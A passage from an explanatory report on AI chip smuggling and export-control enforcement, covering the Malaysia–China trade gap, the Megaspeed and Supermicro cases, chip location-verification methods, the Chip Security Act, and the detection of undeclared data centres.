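Even then, a narrower gap after July 2025 would be hard to read, because shippers could have responded in several ways that all narrow it:

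| What shippers do after the rule | Imports China records from Malaysia | Exports Malaysia records to China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sending chips | Fall | No change | Narrows |
| Get permits and declare the chips | No change | Rise | Narrows |
| Send the chips through another country | Fall | No change | Narrows |
| Hide the chips from both customs offices | Fall | No change | Narrows |
| Hide the chips from Malaysian customs only | No change | No change | Stays the same |

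When permits narrow the gap, Malaysia's own export figure rises, so this case is easy to recognise. The other three ways of narrowing the gap look identical in these two columns, so telling whether the trade stopped or took another route requires figures for the other routes too.

### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Some people kept shipping AI chips without permits. On 5 June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in a consignment in the free trade zone. The paperwork described them as "computer components" in transit through Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Customs valued them at 52.9 million ringgit, about $13 million. On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, worth about $12.2 million and labelled as electric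 components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs suspects one syndicate of five smuggling attempts, including these two.

In both cases the servers came from one Asian country and were on their way to another. Officials didn't name the destination, though China is the obvious guess. Customs did not publicly identify the chips' manufacturer after the June seizure, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, against $180,000 in June, which might mean newer chips or just a different way of valuing them.

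If smugglers regularly label servers as components, trade data should show the same kind of trace that Fisman and Wei found. Malaysia's recorded exports to China would be too high for components and too low for servers, so the gaps in the two categories would have opposite signs. This method works only for goods that enter the export statistics, which goods in transit may not.

The two shipments were worth about $25 million together, less than six days of the 2024–25 gap, which averaged $133 million a month. This comparison doesn't give an interception rate, because nobody knows how much was moving in 2026, but it suggests that two seizures, or even five, are weak evidence that the rule has closed the route. They are better evidence that the rule gives officers legal grounds to act, since the missing permit was itself a breach of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act.

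### Counting what is in the building

The same approach works inside a company. The number of chips that arrived minus the number that left should equal the number on site. Accountants call this reconciliation, and it is strongest when the people who recorded the arrivals and the people who count the stock don't report to each other.

The biggest public example is Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider behind 111,000 of the H100e on Epoch AI's list. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and rents out Nvidia hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. According to Crypto News Navigator, the count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. When Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks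 at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for.

The import figures are at least plausible. They work out at about $34,000 per GPU, including the surrounding server, which is a reasonable price for the newer chips that made up more than half the total. But there are several ordinary reasons why 136,000 and 86,000 might not match. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records. Some hardware may have been in a warehouse, on a ship or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. The two counts may also refer to different dates, and a few months matter a great deal for a company growing this fast. Made-up corrections show how quickly the shortfall could shrink:

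| Assumption | Imported | Found | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as reported | 136,000 | 86,000 | 50,000 |
| 20,000 GPUs counted in both countries | 116,000 | 86,000 | 30,000 |
| The same, plus 15,000 in storage or in transit | 116,000 | 101,000 | 15,000 |

The true shortfall could also exceed the 50,000 chips that Epoch AI's simulation uses as its upper limit, because 136,000 is a minimum.

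American officials had already noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI values the missing 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion, which would account for about half of the Malaysia–China gap if all of them had gone from Malaysia to China. However, no public evidence links the missing chips to the gap, and both calculations used Malaysian customs data.

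Matching serial numbers would settle most of this. With the serial numbers of every chip sold to Megaspeed and every chip on its sites, an investigator could see which ones were missing instead of comparing two totals. Nvidia's sales list would not be enough, because Megaspeed also bought from other suppliers. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, most of the nearly $2 billion of hardware that its Malaysian subsidiary bought early on came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions.

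### What Megaspeed, Nvidia and the investigators say

A spokesperson, apparently for Megaspeed, said that its services fall within permitted cloud activity, according to Crypto News Navigator. Renting chips outside China to Chinese customers, who in Megaspeed's case include the technology company Alibaba, was generally legal at the time. Nvidia sees such rentals as part of keeping American AI in the lead, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. But if 50,000 chips were not in the data centres, legal rentals there would not explain their absence.

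Nvidia has nonetheless stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Department of Justice (2026) described the events in a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

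The departments published this account because a different one was circulating. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that linked the end of the Commerce inquiry to an intervention by Nvidia's lawyer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from prosecutors and notes that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November. House Democrats asked Commerce to provide, by 1 December, its records on the handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

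The accounts agree that a criminal inquiry replaced Commerce's, but disagree about why. More than two years after officials first noticed something odd, the public still doesn't know whether the 50,000 chips are missing or where they are.

The uncertainty also harms others. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports bankers' claims that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia have stalled.

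### Following single shipments and purchases

Individual trade records can sometimes identify a buyer, which national totals can't. Commercial databases collect customs declarations from countries that release them, and these often list the exporter, the importer, the price and a description of the goods. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, searched such data and found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, on their way to two Chinese companies. One route ran through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron in China. The exporters had evidently declared the chips for what they were. Mirror statistics don't reveal that kind of shipment, because neither side has hidden it. Searching individual declarations, however, misses servers shipped as "computer components".

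C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, did the same on a larger scale in September. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.4% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese server figures. The comparison is rough, since the shipments also cover two other countries and an extra year, but it suggests that checking declarations one at a time probably reveals little of the trade.

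C4ADS also looked at who ended up with the chips, which customs data can't show. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The chips were usually a small item in a contract worth millions, and the suppliers were companies without credentials. C4ADS also checked corporate records on Megaspeed and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. That is a reason for closer checks, but it doesn't show where the hardware went.

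C4ADS warns that its figures almost certainly understate the trade. The procurement records cover only about six months, and C4ADS counted a chip only when a document named it, so it would have missed a contract for "AI servers" with no model number. Doubling the 56 to get a yearly figure would not help much, because university purchases tend to bunch around budget deadlines and grants. Purchase dates are also a poor guide to whether smuggling was rising or falling, because a chip bought in late 2025 may have entered China a year or more earlier.

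A longer window would fix the bunching, but not the bias in which buyers the records cover. Public institutions publish procurement records because they spend public money. The private companies that train China's largest models don't have to publish their purchases, and they are the buyers most likely to want thousands of chips.

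## Checking that exported chips are where the records say

A list of serial numbers, like the one that could settle the Megaspeed question, helps only if each number is still on its own machine. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that two men used a hair dryer to move the labels onto fake servers. If the charges are right, this is the clearest known example of paper compliance with chip export controls, because the orders, end-user documents and warehouse stock all looked correct while the real servers were in China.

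The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* outlines the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three directed an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim to be the end user. The servers did reach that company, but a logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

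The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the servers were supposed to be stored, to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team. The manufacturer audited the stock in August 2025, and some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the December inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unboxing the replicas, swapping the labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

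| Check | What it looked at | What was allegedly false |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sales approval | Orders and end-user documents | The named end user |
| Manufacturer's audit, August 2025 | Servers in a rented warehouse | The servers |
| Commerce inspection, December 2025 | Servers, labels and staff statements | All three |

Prosecutors describe the December staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officers believed what they saw. The August audit evidently did not expose the replicas, since the defendants could use them again. The cameras recorded the defendants' preparations, which both visits were likely to miss. In its announcement, the department did not say who owned the cameras or how investigators got the footage, so the case is not evidence that anyone planned to catch fakes this way.

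Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, according to a court filing reported by AsiaOne. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* also reports the plea, citing newly unsealed court documents. Three of the counts match the charges announced in March, and the fourth concerns obstruction of justice. The plea is the only conviction in the case so far, and it does not prove the allegations against the other two men. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the case. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena that could matter to his defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*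 (Patel, 2026). Supermicro, which is not a defendant, ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two.

### Six ways to check a location

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check where exported chips are, and think all six could be running within about a year. They rate how hard each is to evade, how established it is and how much access it needs. They discuss cost only in the text, so the last column below summarises their remarks.

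| Check | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive | Software could do much of the review |
| Site visits | High | Established | Invasive | Labour-intensive and costly |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Lower than for visits |
| Directed video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive | Lower than for visits |
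| Random return requests | High | Novel | Relatively invasive | No travel, but embassies need storage and trained staff |
| Signal delay | High | Novel | Not invasive | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year |

A "high" rating means that state-backed buyers, companies using intermediaries and professional brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. A "low" rating means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, and nobody has tested the checks against real adversaries. The high rating for site visits is hard to reconcile with the Supermicro allegations unless inspectors do much more than read labels.

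Document tracing follows a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping manifests, bills of lading and the records of the building that received them. Its strongest step is comparing a company's records with outside ones, such as the carrier's tracking data. But it gets weaker as chips move along the supply chain. Some buyers deal with Nvidia directly, while others go through server builders or distributors who sell to scattered resellers. An American seller is generally liable for what happens after a resale only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion, though it is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. American auditors also cannot easily get a foreign reseller's files. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see the method mainly as a check that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers.

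Document tracing would probably have found little in the Supermicro case. The alleged buyer took delivery of the servers, so the records of their arrival in Southeast Asia could have been genuine. Investigators would have needed records of the second journey, when the logistics firm moved the servers in unmarked boxes.

Before a site visit, the company sends in its export licence, a rack map, an inventory with serial numbers and the names of the people who will show the inspectors round. On site, the inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory. BIS has only a rough idea of what should be there, because licence applications and export filings count everything shipped to a customer, including chips that have since failed, moved or changed hands. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but it does require them from Data Center Validated End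 Users, which are foreign data centres it has approved in advance. These data centres must also report twice a year.

An inspector without a list can still notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds, which is roughly how American officials became suspicious of Megaspeed. To detect subtler problems, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the hosts' credentials against the names submitted beforehand, looking for tampered stickers and testing whether the equipment works. The most reliable test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key, which a replica does not have. This takes longer than reading a sticker, and a warehouse may lack the power supply for an AI server, so inspectors might have to take a few units elsewhere.

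### How many units to check

Inspectors can't test every chip, so they need to know how many to pick. Let f be the fraction of units that are fake and q the chance that an inspector recognises a fake on examining it. A randomly chosen unit exposes the fraud with probability fq, and the chance that at least one of n units does so is

1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

If 5% of the units are fake and inspectors always recognise one, 59 random units give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. The size of the fleet hardly matters. The same 59 units are enough for 10,000 servers or for a million, and a site with only 100 servers needs 45. What matters a great deal is q:

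| Chance of recognising a fake (q) | Detection with 59 units | Units needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 20% | 45% | 299 |
| 10% | 26% | 598 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Halving q doubles the work, and an inspector who only reads stickers could have the q in the table's bottom row if genuine stickers have been put on fake machines. Nearly all the machines in the Supermicro warehouse were presumably replicas, so properly testing one chosen at random would probably have revealed more than reading a thousand labels.

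The table's detection rates are also optimistic, because the formula treats each fake as an independent chance of detection. Replicas from one workshop share the same faults, so a test will usually either expose all of them or miss all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' routine includes a test that works on this kind of replica. With 59 units, the detection rate is then half of 95%, or about 48%, not the 78% in the table, and no larger sample can raise it above 50%. For the same reason, a second visit adds little if the second team repeats the first team's tests. The alleged reuse of the dummies suggests that the defendants expected Commerce's inspectors to check much the same things as the company's auditors.

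Inspectors who pick units off the shelves can find fakes but not missing chips. If they instead pick serial numbers from the seller's records and ask to see those units, f covers both fake and missing chips. With 37% of Megaspeed's GPUs unaccounted for, seven random serial numbers from a complete purchase list would have a 96% chance of including at least one absent chip. An absent chip might be in for repair or at another site, so inspectors would need to investigate further. Inspectors must also choose the units themselves, because a host could steer them away from racks with fakes.

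A clean inspection result is less informative for a whole country than for one building. If inspectors examine 59 units without error and find nothing wrong, up to 5% of the fleet could still be fake or missing. That is 100 chips at a site with 2,000, but 50,000 in a fleet of a million, which equals the whole Megaspeed shortfall. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires inspecting about 3,000 units.

### Cameras and return requests

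Inspectors can check chips by video instead of travelling to the site. One method is to film the hardware continuously with fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material, using cameras in containers that reveal tampering. The other is to have an employee carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives directions. The auditor can ask to see a particular rack or have the employee hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording or an AI-generated feed as live.

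Avellar and Grunewald worry most about fake video, and most of their safeguards address it. They suggest cameras that sign their footage with a built-in certificate, each placed within view of another. The Supermicro allegations involve a different problem, because footage of a dummy server can be authentic. A live walkthrough would have the same weakness as the site visits, since the host has time to prepare. Fixed cameras record the days between inspections, when someone has to carry the real servers out and the replicas in. The medium rating does not reflect this advantage.

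Random return requests would check chips without a site visit. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Trained staff there would check the chips for swapped serial numbers and send them back. The short deadline would make it harder to fetch a chip from another country, and requiring an established courier would create an independent record of where the parcel started. The method should raise q considerably compared with a warehouse visit, because staff can examine the chips at their own pace and with their own tools.

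Data centres could probably tolerate these requests. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. Asking for 59 chips from a fleet of 100,000 would affect 0.06% of them, about an eighth of that rate. The main obstacle is that the registry does not exist. It would have to include chips re-exported from third countries, and foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate. A chip missing from the registry would never be requested. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

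### Timing a chip's answer

Signal delay offers a way to continuously check where chips are without visiting or moving them. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer.

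Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 12 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,200 km of the landmark. For a landmark in Singapore, the shortest possible times are roughly these:

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
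| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Beijing | 4,500 km | 45 ms |

A chip that replies in 12 ms cannot be in Shenzhen, but it may not be in Kuala Lumpur either, because the circle of possible locations also includes much of Sumatra and Borneo. Timing replies to more landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be inside every circle.

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign. If this overhead took 4 of the 12 ms, the chip is within 800 km, but if the overhead is unknown, the limit has to stay at 1,200 km. Overhead can only make the circle bigger, so it can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. A 30 ms reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection would also be consistent with the chip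 being in Shenzhen.

The closer a site is to a border, the less overhead the method can tolerate. Malaysia is far enough from China to leave plenty of room, but Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within about 1.5 ms to show that it is in Vietnam. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy, equivalent to a third of a millisecond of delay, is enough to identify the country in most cases but not the building.

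Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines can make a chip seem closer than it is. This can happen when a landmark subtracts a typical overhead from every reply. If it always subtracts 15 ms, a chip in Shenzhen with an unusually fast line might answer in 27 ms, and the landmark would place it within 1,200 km. A landmark that subtracts nothing can't be fooled this way, because no line beats the physical limit. A cautious landmark would use the higher limit for signals that travel through air, such as microwaves, which is 300 km per millisecond. A 12 ms reply would then place the chip within 1,800 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

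Moving a key out of its chip is a worse problem, because the timing shows only where the key is. A computer in Malaysia holding the extracted key would pass every check while the chip ran in China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want manufacturers to store keys in a secure component that does not release them. Whoever runs a landmark can also falsify its measurements.

Some chips do not respond at all. They may be in a box, in a repair shop, on an isolated network or in China. How long a chip stays unresponsive helps to separate these cases. Suppose that in a fleet of 100,000 chips, 2,000 are offline on any given day for ordinary reasons and 500 have been diverted. On the first day, one in five unresponsive chips is a diverted one. If nearly all the others are back online within a month, and chips fail permanently at the 0.45% a year that the supercomputing centre saw, only about 40 undiverted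 chips are still unresponsive alongside the 500. This reasoning fails for hardware that sits in storage for months, as the Supermicro buyer's servers supposedly did. A replica cannot respond to a landmark, but a real server in a box is not expected to either, so a lack of response does not distinguish them.

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of location checking for the H100. Nvidia says it is developing the technology, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Even at $12.5 million a year, the estimated running cost would be only half a per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

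### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool is free and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States, which are newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Its stated aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

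Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The company has some leverage over its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This requirement matters much less to firms that buy through intermediaries than to those that want to keep buying from Nvidia openly. The tool also currently covers only about 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

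A provider could install the Fleet Intelligence software only on the chips it still has. Its dashboard would then show every chip in the right place, because the diverted ones would not be on it. The software can reveal diversion only if someone compares the number of chips on the dashboard with the number the provider has bought. For Megaspeed, that would have meant comparing 86,000 with 136,000. The purchase count has to include chips from other dealers, which Nvidia's own sales list leaves out.

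The provider also has to let someone outside the company see the data. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits. Without such audits, the result goes to a company whose revenue depends on the customers it monitors.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to make checks of this kind compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports a move that July to add it and two other China-related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December the chair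 of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the three bills needed only his approval to join the package. As of 4 December, the Act was not law and the text of the defence bill had not been released.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's decision two weeks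 later to require location software from some of its customers makes Foster's account easier to believe, but a tool that works for cooperative customers may not be hard to defeat.

The wording of the Act matters more than the dispute over feasibility, because location pings are only one of the mechanisms it permits. The committee's version also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, and Newsroom America lists company attestations among the options. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and if it settled for attestations and scheduled audits, the law would require the kinds of evidence that the Supermicro defendants allegedly faked.

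In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who acknowledges having no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so a company could have time to prepare. The objection is fair, because random sampling protects against a host who doesn't know which units inspectors will pick, but not against one who has had weeks to replace them all. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without any change to the bill.

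The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so a law signed in December 2026 might not affect shipments until December 2027. The requirement would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would apparently come under it only when they next change hands, and a smuggler is unlikely to report that. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. That would make missing chips less useful, whereas location checks can only reveal that they are missing.

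### What BIS can cover

Finding out that a chip is missing is useful only if someone then investigates, and that job falls mostly to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald say a small budget and outdated technology hold the agency back. They think the administration's $450 million request for fiscal 2027, which comes with 1,077 positions, would not fully close the gap. The whole request is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and it has to pay for controls on every kind of goods with both civilian and military uses.

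There is no official count of controlled chips abroad to compare with those 1,077 positions, because BIS's files record shipments, not stocks. If an inspector needs two minutes to find and read a serial number, checking Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would take one person about 4,500 hours, or roughly two and a half working years. Checking a random sample of 59 would take about two hours. Even a small agency can therefore check a large site by sampling, but the request would need to pay for getting a trained person there with a complete list of the chips and a test that can detect a good replica.

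Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the cheaper checks to decide where to send inspectors. Signal-delay checks would run all the time, video checks would follow when chips stop responding, and inspectors would visit only high-risk buyers or sites where something is wrong. They also propose that BIS accredit private auditors to share the work. No such accreditation exists yet, and auditors paid by the firms they inspect have a reason to be lenient.

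The combination would work best for chips running in a data centre whose owner has agreed to be monitored. A buyer like the one in the Supermicro case, whose stock was supposedly still in boxes, would produce no signal. BIS would have to treat months without a signal from hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware as a reason to visit and open the boxes.

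## Finding data centres that nobody declared

Every check on exported chips starts from a list of serial numbers, licences or buyers. Inspectors can test whether the listed chips are where the owner says they are, but not whether the list leaves out other chips or buildings. A company that owns ten data centres, declares nine and follows the rules at those nine would pass.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had agreed to let the agency inspect its nuclear material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that inspectors had missed the programme even though Iraq did some of the work in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. The main weakness was in the inspection system itself, which, as the IAEA later explained, focused on the material and activities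 that a state had declared. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information, and national governments held what little existed.

Finding the rest of Iraq's nuclear programme took years. According to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, 34 IAEA teams made 573 site inspections between May 1991 and July 1997 (*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, 1997). In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that sign up to it declare more of their nuclear work and open more places to inspectors. According to an IAEA text published by the Acronym Institute, the agency had always had the authority to check that states' declarations were complete, but its ordinary agreements gave it few tools to do it.

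### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) apply the same distinction to AI in *How to Catch a GPU*. They sorted the policies in eight proposed international AI agreements, none of which is in force, into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping tracking, and finding hidden capacity. They then asked how each task changes as better algorithms get more out of each chip and so reduce the amount of compute that matters.

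Monitored sites increase in number and become more expensive to watch, but each chip is as easy to watch as before. If inspectors cannot resolve their doubts about a site, they can have its power cut off.

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few suppliers, governments could track chips from the factory or, in the worst case, stop production. If simpler chips became good enough to matter, someone might build a secret factory, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

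Hidden capacity has no such choke point. The smaller a site is, the less it looks like a data centre and the more ordinary buildings it could be mistaken for. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection of hidden sites to be the first task to fail. But because progress on detection may be harder to achieve, they do not conclude that most research money should go there.

The proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that an H100 sustains 40% of its rated speed, and we can use that figure to estimate how large a data centre each limit implies.

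| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | H100s needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 20,000 |

Given enough time, a developer could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with 200 chips, so it matters a great deal how small a site a search can find.

### What satellites can see

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from the number and size of the cooling units. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the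 figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs fade with size:

| Site | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly much larger buildings |
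| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips fits into about 2,000 m². Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, so an array of cooling towers on such a small building is unusual. A facility with the computing power of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the exterior.

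The limit of about 10 MW comes from one test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit can also be too optimistic, because some larger sites may be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

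### Whether an electricity meter gives a cluster away

A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, and utilities record this pattern. But Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that the records identify small sites. At 10 MW, a steady load could also be a smelter, a paper mill or one of 137 known American cryptocurrency mines. At 100 kW, it could belong to any of millions of mid-size businesses.

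Parshall is more optimistic, at least for a country whose grid data the inspectors can trust. Parshall considers distributed training, in which many small clusters, or "islands", each train a copy of the model and periodically exchange updates. The smallest island has 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, roughly what 20 American households use.

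Parshall looks at the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while an island's is close to 1. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that average more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same share held across the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 places to visit, while a model of the national building stock gives fewer than ten. Inspectors could manage either number, but the comparison applies only to clusters of about thirty chips or more, because a 16-chip island draws only 26 kW.

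Utilities have found loads this small before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year, at some 4,000 sites of 20–40 kW each by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power flowing into its lines with the power recorded on customers' meters. This method would miss a covert data centre that pays its bill, because the meter records all the power it uses. Sacramento's utility is a closer precedent, because it flagged customers whose metered use averaged more than 3.8 kW and gave the lists to police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over the practice.

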